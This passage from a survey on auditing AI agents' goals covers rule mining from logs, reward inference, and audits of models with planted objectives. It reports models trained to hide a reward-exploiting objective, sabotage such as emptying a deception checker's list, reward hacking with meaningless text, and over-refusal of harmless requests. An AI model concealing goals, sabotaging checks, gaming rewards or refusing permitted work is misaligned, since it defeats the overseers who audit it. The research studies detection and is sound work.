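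PriTL can also establish that no rule exists within its search limits. Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol by which two parties exchange secrets bit by bit. With up to five secrets, PriTL found that one party was more likely to learn the other's secrets first in one version than in the other. With six or seven secrets, it returned nothing. Because the search is exhaustive, this means that no formula within its limits on length and nesting separates the two versions by more than 0.05. When most other miners return nothing, the user can't tell whether the search missed a rule.

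These guarantees depend on exact probabilities, which PriTL computes from a complete model of the policy and its environment. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent, so an auditor would have to estimate the probabilities from runs. The auditor would need about 1,600 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between probabilities of 50% and 55% on a single rule chosen in advance. Someone must also first sort the policies into desirable and undesirable ones, and an auditor often doesn't know which group the audited agent's policy belongs in.

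### Questions that separate rival rules

When several rules fit the same log, the most useful new run is one that satisfies some of them and breaks others. Roy and Huang (2026) build a learner on this idea in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. The learner lists every formula up to a certain length that is consistent with the answers so far, takes one as its current hypothesis, and compares it with a rival. If some sequence of events satisfies one and breaks the other, the learner asks a teacher only whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with any others inconsistent with that answer. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas mean the same, and the learner drops the rival without asking.

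In one example, the intended rule for a delivery robot is that each pickup must be followed by a delivery before the next pickup. A looser rule requires only a delivery at some point after each pickup. The sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the looser rule but breaks the intended one, so a single answer about whether that sequence is acceptable decides between them.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target rules with a simulated teacher. For 20 targets the learner could ask about any sequence of events, and for the other 16 it could ask only about sequences that were possible in one of four simulated environments. When it compared its hypothesis with every other remaining candidate rule, it found a correct rule in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 answers for the 20 targets and 12.5 for the 16, including ten about random sequences at the start. The longest targets,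 which had up to 5.1 million candidate rules, took 20.9 answers on average. That is close to the 22 it would need if each answer halved the number of candidates.

The learner was less reliable when it compared its hypothesis with only three rivals before stopping. In the simulated environments, it then ended with a wrong rule in 135 of its 320 runs. Testing each wrong rule on 300 random runs exposed only 21 of them. The others gave the wrong answer on at most about 0.2% of random runs. A mined rule can therefore pass a sizeable random test and still be wrong, even when a single well-chosen run would refute it.

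Some rival rules agree on every possible run, so no run can tell them apart. In a taxi simulation, "the passenger is delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and then delivered" are equivalent because a passenger can't be delivered without being picked up. The learner came across about 310 such rivals per run in the simulated environments, compared with about 14 where any sequence was possible. Separating them would require changing the simulation, for example by letting a passenger start inside the taxi.

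An auditor could use the same idea to choose which conversations to stage. Suppose the rules "no refund comes before an identity check" and "every conversation starts with an identity check" both fit the shop's log. A customer who only asks about delivery times would distinguish them, because only the first rule allows the agent to answer without a check. The auditor would use the agent's behavior in place of the teacher's answer.

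This substitution has two drawbacks. A teacher judges any sequence the learner presents, while an agent gives one response to a situation, which may fit both rules. An agent can also respond differently to the same situation. The learner permanently deletes every formula that contradicts an answer, so one atypical response could remove the right rule. Repeating each staged conversation ten times would reduce this risk, and 16 questions would then take only 160 runs. Roy and Huang leave noisy answers and human teachers to future work.

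### Larger vocabularies and unknown tasks

Most of these experiments used between two and four event labels, whereas the public traces of language-model agents that Cho and colleagues analysed had up to 42. The grammar behind the robot's 930 candidates generates about 37,000 formulas over four colours before pruning, and would generate about 400 million over 42 labels. The number of formulas also grows with the length of the rules. With only three labels, Roy and Huang's program had to generate 31 million formulas when they raised the maximum length from eight symbols to nine.

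The researchers could also be sure that their labels were right, because there is no doubt about whether a simulated robot is on a blue tile. A program that labels a customer as annoyed, however, may be mistaken. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) argues that learning algorithms need to allow for doubt about what a trace contains, as well as about whether it is a good example.

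In nearly every test, the true rule was among those the program could return. Roy and Huang's experiments with hints suggest what happens when it isn't. They gave the learner incorrect hints about the type of rule to look for and let it restrict its search accordingly. The learner then ended with a wrong rule in 26 of 100 runs without an environment and in 37 of 80 runs with one. It reported no failure in these runs because a wrong rule in the restricted set agreed with every answer. Likewise, if the shop's agent pursues customer contentment and no label covers it, a miner may return the voucher rule with a high score.

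The experiments with planners and trained policies defined what the agent was pursuing as its assigned task. A planner like POMCP has no prompt that might conflict with its reward. The experiments therefore could not show whether a miner would detect an agent that follows its instructions for reasons of its own. PriTL's comparison of policies trained on different tasks comes closest to testing this, but the researchers had already sorted the policies by task.

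In a simulated navigation task, Shah and colleagues moved the hazards before every demonstration, so the agent had to reach the same places by new routes. Such changes can help distinguish a goal from a habit. But the researchers had programmed this agent to follow the true rule, so they already knew it would adapt.

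## Experiments with language models whose training objective is known

Nobody has a full list of what a language model learned to pursue in training, so researchers test inference methods on models they have trained further on an objective they chose. They give the method the model's behaviour, but not the objective, and then compare the objective it infers with the one they chose.

Knowing a model's training objective is slightly less informative than knowing its goal. For example, a model rewarded for politeness may have learned only to be brief, if short answers happened to score well for politeness. The difference appears only in situations that the training left out, such as a request for a long and polite letter.

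### Inferring a reward from pairs of outputs

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, worked with small language models that they had trained to write less toxic text. The training reward came from a toxicity classifier, a separate program that scores how abusive a text is. The inference method never sees those scores. For each prompt, it gets one continuation from the trained model and one from the original model, each about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It then works as follows:

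1. It turns each continuation into a list of numbers, called features, by averaging the language model's internal representation of the words. For the model Llama-3.2-1B, that representation has 2,048 numbers.
2. It assumes that the reward R is a weighted sum of the features. Before seeing any data, it treats each weight as a random number centred on zero.
3. It treats the trained model's continuation as the preferred one in each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that preference is 1/(1 + exp(−αd)), where d is the preferred text's reward minus the other's and α is a fixed constant. If α is 1, equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.
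4. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a posterior, which is a distribution over all the possible weights. A wide posterior means that many different rewards fit the pairs.
5. It repeats this over five batches of pairs, using the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next.

The inferred reward ranked the trained model's text higher in 75% of pairs with Llama-3.2-1B and in 77% with a model eight times larger. It was better at separating toxic texts from harmless ones, scoring a random harmless text above a random toxic one 83% of the time with the smaller model and 92% with the larger (AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92). On a second task, where training rewarded helpfulness, the method ranked about 73% of pairs correctly at both sizes.

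The reward probably could not have scored perfectly on the pairs. Even on high-risk prompts, the original models wrote toxic text only about 12% to 26% of the time, so in many pairs neither text was toxic. In those pairs, the reward could distinguish the two texts only by some other effect of the training.

Bou and colleagues measure the width of the posterior by the logarithm of its determinant, which fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. This is a very large fall in volume, but it is spread over 2,048 weights, so the typical uncertainty about each weight fell by only about 16%. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76.0% for one round and 75.2% for five. Dividing the same pairs into rounds would leave an exact posterior unchanged, so the shrinkage must come from extra data or from approximations in the calculation. The posterior covers only weighted sums of these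 features, so a narrow posterior does not rule out other kinds of reward.

The researchers also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether the method could detect unfamiliar text. The variance of the inferred reward identified the marked outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity score alone did little better than chance. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with the output's distance from the training data, but much of this follows from the mathematics, because the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of each squared feature times the uncertainty of its weight, which is itself a kind of squared distance from the average text. The variance is therefore a good detector of unusual text, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would expose a reward that had come to depend on a keyword. Testing that would require training data in which the keyword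 and the preferred answer occurred together.

The most demanding test was to retrain the original model on the inferred reward. Rewards from the second round or later reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier had. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to write meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which are not abusive. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the designer of the score did not intend. It was hard to predict from the reward's accuracy on recorded pairs.

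The method has two limits for auditing agents. First, it scores single short texts, so it cannot express a rule about the order of steps, such as checking identity before issuing a refund. Second, its output is 2,048 weights on numbers that mean nothing individually. Someone who did not already suspect toxicity would have to read the texts with the highest and lowest scores and guess what they had in common.

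### Extra weight on the pairs a reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, used a similar set-up, with 20,000 pairs for each model. They argue that the most informative pairs are "failures", in which the inferred reward ranks the two texts wrongly or scores them almost equally. Their method adds a second component to the reward, trained only on failures, and requires the preferred text in these pairs to win by a larger margin or with a higher probability. The program can identify failures from its own scores or from true toxicity labels, if these are supplied.

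The table compares a standard method with both versions on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. F1 and AUROC measure how well the inferred reward classifies texts as toxic or harmless. The last column shows the distance between the inferred reward and the true one after removing differences of scale. It ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2.

| Method | F1 | AUROC | Distance from the true reward |
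|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified from true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures identified from the reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels classified best but was further from the true reward than the standard method. (The paper's text gives it the lowest distance, but its table contradicts this.) Patel and colleagues prove that constraints from failures shrink the set of rewards that fit, but a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. If both texts in a pair are harmless and the trained model's is very slightly ruder, the true reward ranks the pair "wrongly". Requiring the trained model's text to score higher by a wide margin then rules out the true reward. An auditor without labels can't tell these pairs from real mistakes.

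In the retraining test, models trained on the failure-aware reward wrote toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard method's reward and 4% for the original classifier. The failure-aware reward is a small neural network, which makes it even harder to read than a weighted sum. The researchers broke down its results by type of abuse and found, for instance, that it alone was right on 403 insults, while the standard method alone was right on 155. But those types came from another classifier, so the breakdown can only use categories that somebody has already thought of.

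### From a score to readable objectives

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to make the inferred reward readable. They start from a known result about training that maximises a reward R while penalising departures from the original model with strength β. At the optimum, the trained model's probability for a response is the original model's probability times exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's is therefore R/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

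Suppose the shop's original model offered vouchers in 10% of conversations and the trained one offers them in 80%. The logarithm is ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.1 for a voucher and ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.5 for no voucher. The difference, 3.6, is how much the training seems to have favoured vouchers. If the original model had already offered them in 78% of conversations, the difference would be only 0.1. The method therefore recovers only what training changed, not tendencies the model already had. It also counts accidental side effects of training as part of the reward.

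Nobody can list every possible response, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to do the comparison. The network receives one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. They tested this method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The inferred and true rewards had a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.89, and they agreed on which of two responses was better in 84% to 88% of cases.

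GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answers of a model retrained on the inferred reward to those of the original trained model 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In one comparison, direct preference optimisation, which builds no separate reward, came slightly closer to 50% (49.6% against 48.1%). Reproducing a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method has found an objective a person could read.

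For readability, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature raises or lowers the reward by a definite amount. Given 100 to 500 examples of known reward hacking, the program flags features that make unusually large contributions to the reward in those examples. GPT-4o then labels each flagged feature by summarising the passages that activate it most.

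For a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, this produced 22 features in four families:

- wordy elaboration (8 features)
- repetition (6)
- unnecessary caveats (5)
- padding with lists (3)

A reader can understand these labels at once, but GPT-4o wrote them from passages in the hacked examples, so we would expect them to describe the hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who already knows about the problem has to supply the examples. The features also belong to the inferred reward, and the language model itself may compute something different.

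Intervening on the features gives better evidence. When the researchers retrained an over-cautious model with a penalty on its flagged features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused about 90% of harmful ones. The flagged features evidently contributed a lot to the excess refusals.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a tool that writes objectives directly as sentences. It receives copies of the model saved at successive points in training, along with the reward for each response. It finds the prompts where its current list of objectives explains the reward worst. A language model reads how the responses to those prompts changed during training and proposes new objectives, such as "Increase response length and verbosity". Obj-Disco keeps the one that explains most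 of the remaining reward, provided that other language models score it consistently and the score follows a smooth trend over training.

In one test, the true reward was a weighted sum of three objectives written as sentences. A model retrained on Obj-Disco's list of objectives earned over 90% as much true reward as the original trained model. This measures whether the list has the same effect as the true objectives, so a list of different objectives could also score well. For example, if short summaries also tend to leave out minor details, rewarding brevity would produce much the same model as rewarding the omission of minor details.

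Obj-Disco also found objectives that nobody had intended. In 20 of 34 trials with a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, it reported a misaligned objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts. A language model asked to suggest objectives from a random sample of responses found none. But Obj-Disco is given the reward model's scores, which a blind test would withhold. It also uses saved copies of the model, which an outside auditor would seldom have. It found misaligned objectives in three of four trials when it had all the copies, but in only one of four when it had just the first and last.

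Even when people can read an objective, they may not recognise it in behaviour. Chen and colleagues showed participants example responses chosen to illustrate an objective, and the participants picked the right sentence out of four only 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### A model that conceals its objective

None of these models had been trained to hide anything. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to hide its objective, and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

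The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate responses during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model in three stages. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that described about fifty flaws, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films, include unnecessary decimal places or add chocolate to recipes. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited these flaws, but left five of the flaws out of this stage. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective when asked about it.

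The five held-back flaws test whether the model has a goal, which most of the other experiments do not. The model had read about these flaws but had not been trained to act on them, and it exploited them anyway. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not generalize to them in this way. Someone mining rules from ordinary conversations might get the same list for both versions, with one rule about chocolate and another about decimal places, even though only the first version behaved as though the rules had a common purpose.

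Some successful techniques bypassed the model's training to conceal. In the original experiment, having the model write the user's next message revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both techniques failed on the replica. The replica's internal activity was more informative. A single sparse autoencoder feature became active when the model recommended a film, quoted a country's population or added needless decimals, which suggests that these behaviours share a mechanism. The researchers were unsure whether this finding would have led an auditor to the objective.

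Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game against the original model. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were key to winning, and someone with only a log of the model's behaviour would have neither. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

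### Many planted behaviours

One concealed objective is too few for comparing methods. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each by two training methods and with two kinds of training against confession, for a total of 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

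| Tools given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A second model writes varied set-ups in which the target plays the user | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

These averages combine very different results. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. On the hardest group, which learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that acquired an unwanted goal by accident.

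Some failures would affect a rule miner too. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it, and a log without such researchers would contain no trace of it. In another case, the investigator read summaries that plainly described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, but mistook this for flattery.

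Most of these behaviours appear in conversation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) came closer to auditing agents at work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing program then generated about 2,100 transcripts, many from multi-step programming tasks. In one task, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. Its fix was to empty the list of things the program checked for.

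A human auditor using the program's reports and transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Coin tosses would do this one time in 32. The program alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the individual acts of sabotage correctly, but its averages and overall summary obscured them among many other kinds of odd behaviour. A miner that keeps only common rules would also lose them. The saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to conceal what they were doing.

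### How to test a rule miner on planted objectives

None of these experiments mined temporal rules or automata from the traces of a model with a planted objective. The ingredients for such a test exist, and the shop shows how one might work. Researchers could prepare four agents that each offer vouchers in about 80% of conversations:

- One has learned to keep customers contented by whatever means are available.
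- One has learned only to imitate conversations that contain vouchers.
- One has had no special training, but its prompt tells it to offer vouchers.
- One runs in a harness that adds the offers automatically.

A fifth agent, with no planted behaviour, would serve as a control. The miner would receive the five logs with no indication of which agent produced each. Whoever chose the event labels would also have to be unaware of the objectives, because a label such as "voucher offered" partly reveals the objective.

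The researchers could most easily measure whether the voucher rule appears near the top of the miner's list for the first four agents, and how many equally striking rules the miner reports for the control. A good miner should do well on this, but the rule would be the same for all four agents. It is harder to measure whether the mined rules help someone predict which agent will find a substitute once vouchers, the prompt's instruction and the harness's automatic offers are gone. To find out, the researchers could compare these predictions with those of auditors who had read the same traces without the mined rules.

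Such a test would need many planted objectives and long logs. If a miner succeeded on 7 of 14 objectives, its true success rate could be from about 23% to 77%. If an agent acted on its objective in only 1% of runs, the researchers would need about 900 runs for a 95% chance of recording at least five examples for the miner to learn from.

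## State diagrams mined from language-model agents' logs

An auditor usually has a working agent's logs but no planted objective to compare the results with. Researchers who mine state diagrams from such logs therefore check the diagrams in other ways, such as by testing whether a diagram fits new runs or helps a weaker agent with the same task.

### Merging states by the last event

Cho and colleagues build their diagrams in four steps:

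1. Label each message by fixed rules, such as the name of the tool it calls.
2. Arrange the labelled runs as a tree of the kind that Ammons and colleagues used, called a prefix tree.
3. Merge all the states that the same event leads to. Every point in the tree that follows a lookup, for example, becomes a single "lookup" state.
4. Delete any arrow that the log uses only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

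Suppose the shop's log contains 50 runs of "check, lookup, refund, close" and 50 of "lookup, check, refund, close". The tree has nine states, counting the start. After merging, five remain:

| Last event | What may come next (times seen) |
|---|---|
| None (start) | check (50), lookup (50) |
| check | lookup (50), refund (50) |
| lookup | check (50), refund (50) |
| refund | close (100) |
| close | nothing |

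The diagram records only which event may directly follow which. Process miners have long drawn such diagrams, which they call directly-follows graphs.

In all 100 runs, a check comes before the refund. But the diagram also accepts "lookup, refund, close", because it allows a run to start with a lookup and a refund to follow a lookup. The diagram loses the identity rule because its "lookup" state doesn't record whether a check came earlier. It also lets a run stop in any state, so it cannot express the rule that the agent eventually closes the ticket.

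Each diagram always has one more state than its dataset has labels. The twelve public datasets have 6 to 42 labels, so their diagrams have 7 to 43 states, and the small diagrams are not evidence that the agents behave simply.

Cho and colleagues altered real traces to test how much the diagrams exclude. The diagrams rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose events had been shuffled, but they were less reliable at detecting a missing step, such as a skipped identity check. When the researchers deleted a single event from customer-service traces, the diagrams still accepted between 20% and 39% of them, depending on the type of business.

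### How many runs a complete diagram needs

Suppose the complete diagram has r arrows, and each appears in a run with probability at least p. The chance that N independent runs all miss a particular arrow is at most (1 − p) to the power N, which is less than e^(−Np). The chance that they miss at least one of the r arrows is therefore less than r × e^(−Np). To keep that below a chosen risk δ, one needs

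N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

The diagram for SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, has 51 arrows. With p at 1% and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 693 runs to catch all 51, only a little over twice the 300 it gives for a single arrow. The figure of 300 matches the 3/n bound for clean refunds.

However, the proof leaves out the fourth step, the filter, which usually deletes an arrow that appears only once in the log. The proof counts such an arrow as found. With the same p and δ, about 920 runs are needed to see every arrow in at least two runs. The auditor also cannot determine p from the log, because an arrow that never appeared could have any small probability. If the shop's agent skips the check in one run in 1,000, the formula gives about 6,900 runs.

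### Fit and failure prediction

Cho and colleagues measure fit as the share of a run's events that the diagram can follow. On new runs, fit was at least 0.997 for every dataset, but it predicted whether a run would succeed no better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.5).

Their successful predictor recorded, for each state in the diagram, how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. It also measured how improbable each step was, based on how often past runs had taken it. On held-out runs, it predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.94, with the best result on the phone-company tasks in τ²-Bench.

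Much of this accuracy doesn't depend on the diagram. On the same phone-company tasks, a small neural network scored 0.962 in cross-validation using simple statistics, such as event counts and run length, and 0.969 using the information organised by state. For SWE-agent, a simpler predictor scored 0.793 using sequence statistics and 0.813 with the diagram. The diagram improves the scores slightly, but accurate failure prediction is weak evidence that its states are the right ones. Failure here also means failing the developer's task, which could happen because the agent was pursuing something else or because the task was too hard.

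### One diagram for four models

The τ²-Bench traces come from four models that did the same tasks with the same tools: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one diagram from all four models' traces, and it replayed each model's traces with a fit of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does.

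The perfect fit follows almost entirely from how the diagram is built. Merging states never removes an arrow, so until the fourth step the diagram accepts every run used to build it. If one model offered vouchers in every run and another never did, a diagram built from both logs would still fit both perfectly, because it would contain the arrows each model used.

A more informative test is to build the diagram from one model's traces and replay another model's traces on it. The average fit was 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for the phone company. Because this test could have failed, the results are evidence that the models mostly use the same arrows. The remaining differences may still matter. If the runs that didn't fit departed from the diagram halfway through on average, a fit of 0.962 would mean that about one run in thirteen contained a step the other model had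 never taken at that point.

Each comparison used the same harness throughout, so the experiment could not measure the harness's effect or show that it matters more than the model. On τ²-Bench, successful and failed runs also produced diagrams with identical structure, differing only in how often the runs followed each arrow. Because the same arrows appear whether a run succeeds or fails, a shared set of arrows is weak evidence that the four models are pursuing the same thing.

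Cho and colleagues write that the models differ "only in transition probabilities", but those differences can be large. A model that offers vouchers in 10% of runs and one that offers them in 80% could have identical diagrams. The failure predictor's scores show that such differences exist. It averaged 0.877 on the model it had learned from and 0.786 on the others. On the airline tasks, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.773.

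### Separating the model from the harness

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, labelled 143,209 traces of programming agents and compared how often models take each kind of step. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and solved nearly the same share of tasks, but ran on different models. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two of six measures, which included the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of test runs. When the researchers split one agent's repeated runs in half, the halves differed on two or more measures only 6.4% of the time.

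They also tried to recognise agents from eight features, including the share of steps spent reading files and whether the agent stopped without a passing test. Among 107 agents on one general-purpose harness, they identified the right agent 85.5% of the time on code projects not used to build its profile, compared with about 0.9% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the tasks, because the agents had not all worked on the same mix. In a smaller test, 16 agents all did the same tasks in five programming languages. Profiles built from three of the languages identified the right agent in the other two 90.3% of the time.

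Staged situations distinguish models even better. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed three pairs of programming tasks to reveal whether an agent checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. Their method used six short runs to identify which of 24 models was running, and it was correct 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. They had to collect reference runs separately for each harness because the same model may act differently in different harnesses.

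The harness does have a large effect when researchers vary it. Badertdinov and Golubev measured how often two models edited files with the harness's built-in editing tool instead of, for example, writing a small script:

| Model | General-purpose harness | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.0% | 92.4% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 30.9% (Codex) |

The rate for Opus differs by 55 percentage points between harnesses, and the two models differ by more than 36 points within the general-purpose harness. An auditor who compared only GPT-5.5 in the general-purpose harness with Opus in Claude Code could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) raises the same problem about comparisons of agents that run on different models.

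The harness may not account for a fixed share of an agent's performance. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on rules of conduct for banks. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. Another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, did about equally well in all five. The evidence that the harness affects some models more than others is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but if it does, results from one model and harness would be a poor guide to other combinations.

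A setting can matter as much as either. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and in 66.8% at the highest. An auditor who saw only logs from the highest setting might conclude that the model cares about checking its work, even though the operator could mostly switch the behaviour off by lowering the reasoning effort.

The harness and the tasks largely determine which steps are possible, while the model, the harness and the settings all affect how often the agent takes them. The frequencies are better evidence about goals than the arrows are, but even a frequency that clearly comes from the model may reflect only a habit. In the general-purpose harness, Claude Opus 5 used an option that shortens the output in 99.8% of its test commands, compared with 22.7% for Opus 4.6. This rule has almost no exceptions and the harness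 doesn't enforce it, but an auditor can learn very little from it about what the model is pursuing.

### ATLAS and the Alergia algorithm

In ATLAS, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have a language model choose the event labels and then use an algorithm called Alergia to learn the diagram. Alergia also starts from a prefix tree, but it merges two states with the same label only if similar things happen after them. For each possible next event, it compares how often that event follows the two states. It treats the frequencies as compatible if they differ by less than

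√(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits to the two states and ε is a setting. Finally, it turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a diagram in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state.

In the shop's 100 runs, a lookup at the start never leads directly to a refund, while a lookup after a check always does, so the refund frequencies differ by 1. With 50 visits to each state and ε at 0.005, the value Cho and colleagues used when they ran Alergia for comparison, the threshold is 0.49. Alergia therefore keeps the two lookups apart, and the diagram preserves the identity rule. With only ten visits to each state, the threshold would be 1.09. Frequencies can't differ by more than 1, so Alergia would merge the states and the diagram would lose the rule.

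Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs of up to 20 turns on each of 12 test computers that the agent had to break into, and learned a separate chain for each computer. One chain had 57 states. Even if every run had used all its turns, there would be only about seven steps per state, so many of the probabilities must be rough.

To find out whether the chains contained anything useful, the researchers used them to guide two much smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each small model made five attempts on each computer under each form of guidance:

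| Guidance | Successes, 8-billion model | Successes, 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| The most common successful path | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| A short strategy that a stronger model wrote from the chain | 5 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| A longer guide that a stronger model wrote from the chain | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| One suggestion at a time, following the chain | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

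In the best mode, a program tracks the current state in the chain and suggests the next action. The smaller model's success rate rose from 5.0% to 28.3%, a change too large to attribute to chance. All 17 successes came from the model's 20 attempts on four of the 12 computers.

The chains evidently captured steps that work on the computers they came from, but the researchers did not try them on new ones. Some of the gain may have come from other parts of the system. The best mode also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, and the researchers stored the agent's frequent commands with each chain. They could have isolated the chain's contribution by giving the small models the same help based on the raw logs.

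The transfer to a weaker model is better evidence of which steps work on the test computers than of what the original agent was trying to do. Each state in a chain combines an action with the computer's response, and the researchers marked which runs succeeded. Even if the original agent had tried things at random and only occasionally succeeded, a chain learned from its logs could have guided a weaker model.

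Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that a chain doesn't explain the agent's choices. On one computer, the agent exploited a weakness immediately after finding it in only 30% of cases, and kept exploring first in the other 70%. They write that they "do not know exactly why". The diagram would show the same 70% whether the agent was confirming what it had found, following a habit or failing to recognise that it already had what it needed.

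### Intended and accidental variation

An agent's runs can differ because the developer asked it to make a choice, or because the instructions left something open. Fournier and colleagues try to tell these two causes apart in their calculator application, which they ran repeatedly on the same sum. They use process discovery to diagram which tool call follows which and how often, and causal discovery to infer from the calls' timing which ones depend on others. Wherever the resulting diagram branches, a language model searches the application's instructions for a statement that accounts for the branch.

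At one branch, after the "calculator" agent had done a division, either the calculator or the "manager" did the addition that followed. The language model found an instruction to multiply first, then divide, add and subtract, and judged that it implied the branch. The instruction explains why addition follows division, but not why the manager sometimes does it. The researchers noticed the gap, but a fully automatic version of the method might have classed an accidental branch as intended.

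The researchers then gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still called some. When they also rewrote the instructions to forbid this more strictly, only the calculator called tools. That the behaviour stopped when they intervened is better evidence about its cause than the timing of the calls. The manager seems to have done the arithmetic because its instructions were too loose, though the experiment covered only one sum.

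In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, the same group (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) later used such differences to repair agents. They look for features of an agent's intermediate outputs that separate successful runs from failed ones, and add corrective sentences to the agent's prompt. This raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on a set of research tasks. An auditor could use similar prompt changes as a test, because a difference between runs that disappears when the prompt becomes clearer probably came from the prompt.

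### How labels create and hide rules

Fournier and colleagues could see the manager's mistake because each of their labels combined the agent's name with the tool's name. If they had used only the tool's name, an addition by the manager and one by the calculator would have counted as the same event, and no diagram would have shown the mistake.

Labels also affect how important the harness seems. Claude Opus 4.7 used a built-in tool for 5.5% of its file reads in the general-purpose harness and for 90.5% in Claude Code. The model seems to behave very differently in the two harnesses if the labels are tool names, but that difference disappears if every way of reading a file has the same label. Badertdinov and Golubev labelled steps by purpose so that they could compare harnesses. Most of the labels that Cho and colleagues used for τ²-Bench are the names of tools that the harness supplies, and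 four models with the same tools produced nearly the same states, as would be expected with such labels.

Fit gives little guidance on which labels to choose. When Cho and colleagues labeled each message only by its sender, two to four labels remained, and the fit was still at least 0.999. Such a diagram fits well because it excludes very little, and it shows little more than who speaks after whom.

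A label that contains information about the outcome can also create a rule. In one of the twelve datasets, which covers tasks on mobile phones, the last event of each run was labeled "complete" or "incomplete". The failure predictor scored a perfect 1.000 because that label gave the outcome, so Cho and colleagues left the dataset out of their main prediction results.

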